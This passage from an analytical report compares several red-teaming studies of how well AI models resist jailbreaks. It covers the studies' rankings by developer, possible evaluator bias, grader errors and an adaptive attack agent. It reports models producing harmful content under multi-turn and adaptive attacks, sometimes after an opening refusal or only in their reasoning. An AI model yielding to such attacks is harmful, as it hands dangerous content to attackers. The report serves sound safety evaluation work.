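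CAISI has since published findings that fit this message poorly. In July, NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. Evaluators outside the US government have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute agreed with CAISI's conclusion about Kimi K3, and according to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

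CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without filters and the US models with them, which would favour the US models even if CAISI's staff were unbiased. This difference is a better reason for caution than possible political bias.

#### The Fudan-led study

A Chinese university has no obvious reason to favour US models, so the study by Ma and colleagues is a useful check on national bias. It ranked the two Chinese models last under attack:

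| Model | Developer | Responses judged safe under attack | Safe rate on ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 54% | 92% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 46% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 41% | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | 33% | 80% |
| Doubao 1.8 | ByteDance | 31% | 82% |

Grok 4.1 Fast, priced at $0.70, had the lowest score on ordinary benchmarks but did better under attack than Gemini 3 Pro, priced at $14. Cisco also found that Grok did better than Gemini under multi-turn attacks when Grok's reasoning was on, but worse when it was off.

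The percentages are less trustworthy than the models' ranking. The grader, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, classed 81% of GPT-5.2's responses as refusals but only 54% as safe, so it classed at least a quarter of them as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues note that a response can begin with a refusal and then give harmful content, but that seems unlikely to happen so often. Grader errors are a more plausible explanation. The jailbreaks' own graders gave the same ranking, except that the two Chinese models tied.

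The ordinary benchmarks may have been unfair to Qwen3-VL. To save money, Ma and colleagues used another Qwen model to remove easy prompts from three of the five benchmarks, which left the prompts that were difficult for a related model.

#### Companies that sell security

Cisco, like F5, sells protection for AI systems. In the data sheet for AI Defense, Cisco describes existing security controls as "oblivious to AI infrastructure". Both companies benefit if AI models in general look vulnerable, which is a reason to doubt the high attack success rates they report. It is a weaker reason to doubt how they rank models, because a customer worried about any model might buy the same product.

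Cisco's rankings also show no simple national bias. In its test of open-weight models, the least robust model came from Mistral, a French company, and the most robust came from Google, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

#### Ubicloud

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud, a cloud company that promotes open-source alternatives to closed services, would benefit if open-weight models looked safe. It commissioned another company, Superagent.sh, to do the comparison. The study reports two sets of scores, each covering jailbreaks and four other kinds of test, and higher scores indicate safer models.

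| Model | Fixed benchmarks | Adaptive testing | Successful adaptive jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.95 | 90.0 | 1 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.77 | 58.1 | 5 of 12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.55 | 50.2 | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.90 | 35.3 | 9 of 12 |

On the fixed benchmarks, two of the open models almost matched Claude. In the adaptive tests, an agent running on GLM-5.2 designed attacks for each model and changed its approach when one failed. All three open models lost at least 35 points, while Claude lost five. Some failures appeared only in a model's written reasoning, while its final answer was a refusal. Those failures matter if customers or attackers can see the reasoning, but a grader that reads only final answers would miss them.

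The adaptive result is more credible because it goes against Ubicloud's interest in open models. But it benefits anyone who sells filters, and the study recommends adding purpose-built filters. Superagent.sh also used Claude Opus 4.8, which ranked first, to help run and write up the study.

The sample is too small to rank all four models. If Claude and Kimi were equally robust, chance would still produce a gap as large as one jailbreak against five about 15% of the time. The gap between Claude and DeepSeek is much harder to attribute to chance. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but by Kaur's rule 12 adaptive attempts may be closer to a single trial. The agent also saw each model's weakest benchmark results before choosing its attacks, so the test was not the same for all four models.

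### Where the rankings agree

The table ranks developers within each test, with 1 for the most robust. The ranks use average multi-turn attack success rate for the closed models in Cisco's test, universal jailbreaks for FAR.AI, safe responses under attack for the Fudan-led study, and adaptive jailbreaks for Ubicloud. F5's column uses each developer's best score in August. A dash means the test did not include the developer or no rank is available.

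| Developer | Cisco, closed models | FAR.AI | Fudan-led study | F5 | Ubicloud | Cisco, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 (tie) | — | 1 | 1 | — |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 (tie) | 1 | 4 | — | 2 |
| Google | 5 | 3 | 3 | — | — | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 or lower | — | — |
| Alibaba | — | — | 4 | 3 | — | 6 |
| DeepSeek | — | — | — | 6 or lower | 4 | 5 |
| **Developers in test** | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more | 4 | 8 |

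Anthropic came first or tied for first in all four tests that included it. The evaluators were two security companies, a nonprofit and a contractor for a cloud company, so they probably don't share an interest in flattering Anthropic. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, also found the Claude and GPT families the most consistently robust in 2025. The main exception is Agarwal's small audit, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst.

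OpenAI did better than Google in all three tests that included closed models from both. Cisco and the Fudan-led team each tested the flagships GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both found GPT-5.2 more robust. The two models cost almost the same ($15.75 and $14), so price is a poor explanation for the difference.

Other developers' ranks are less stable. xAI came last or second to last in Cisco's and FAR.AI's tests but second in the Fudan-led test. In Cisco's tests, Google ranked last among developers of closed models and first among developers of open ones, so a developer's rank in one test may not apply to all its models.

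Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence when they share materials. The Fudan-led team and Superagent.sh both used requests from StrongREJECT, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and Agarwal used StrongREJECT. A developer that trained its models to refuse those public requests could do well in all three studies. Graders can also share weaknesses, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a verdict that people rejected. FAR.AI and Cisco both ranked Anthropic and OpenAI above Google and xAI, and their agreement is more convincing because they used different requests and attacks.
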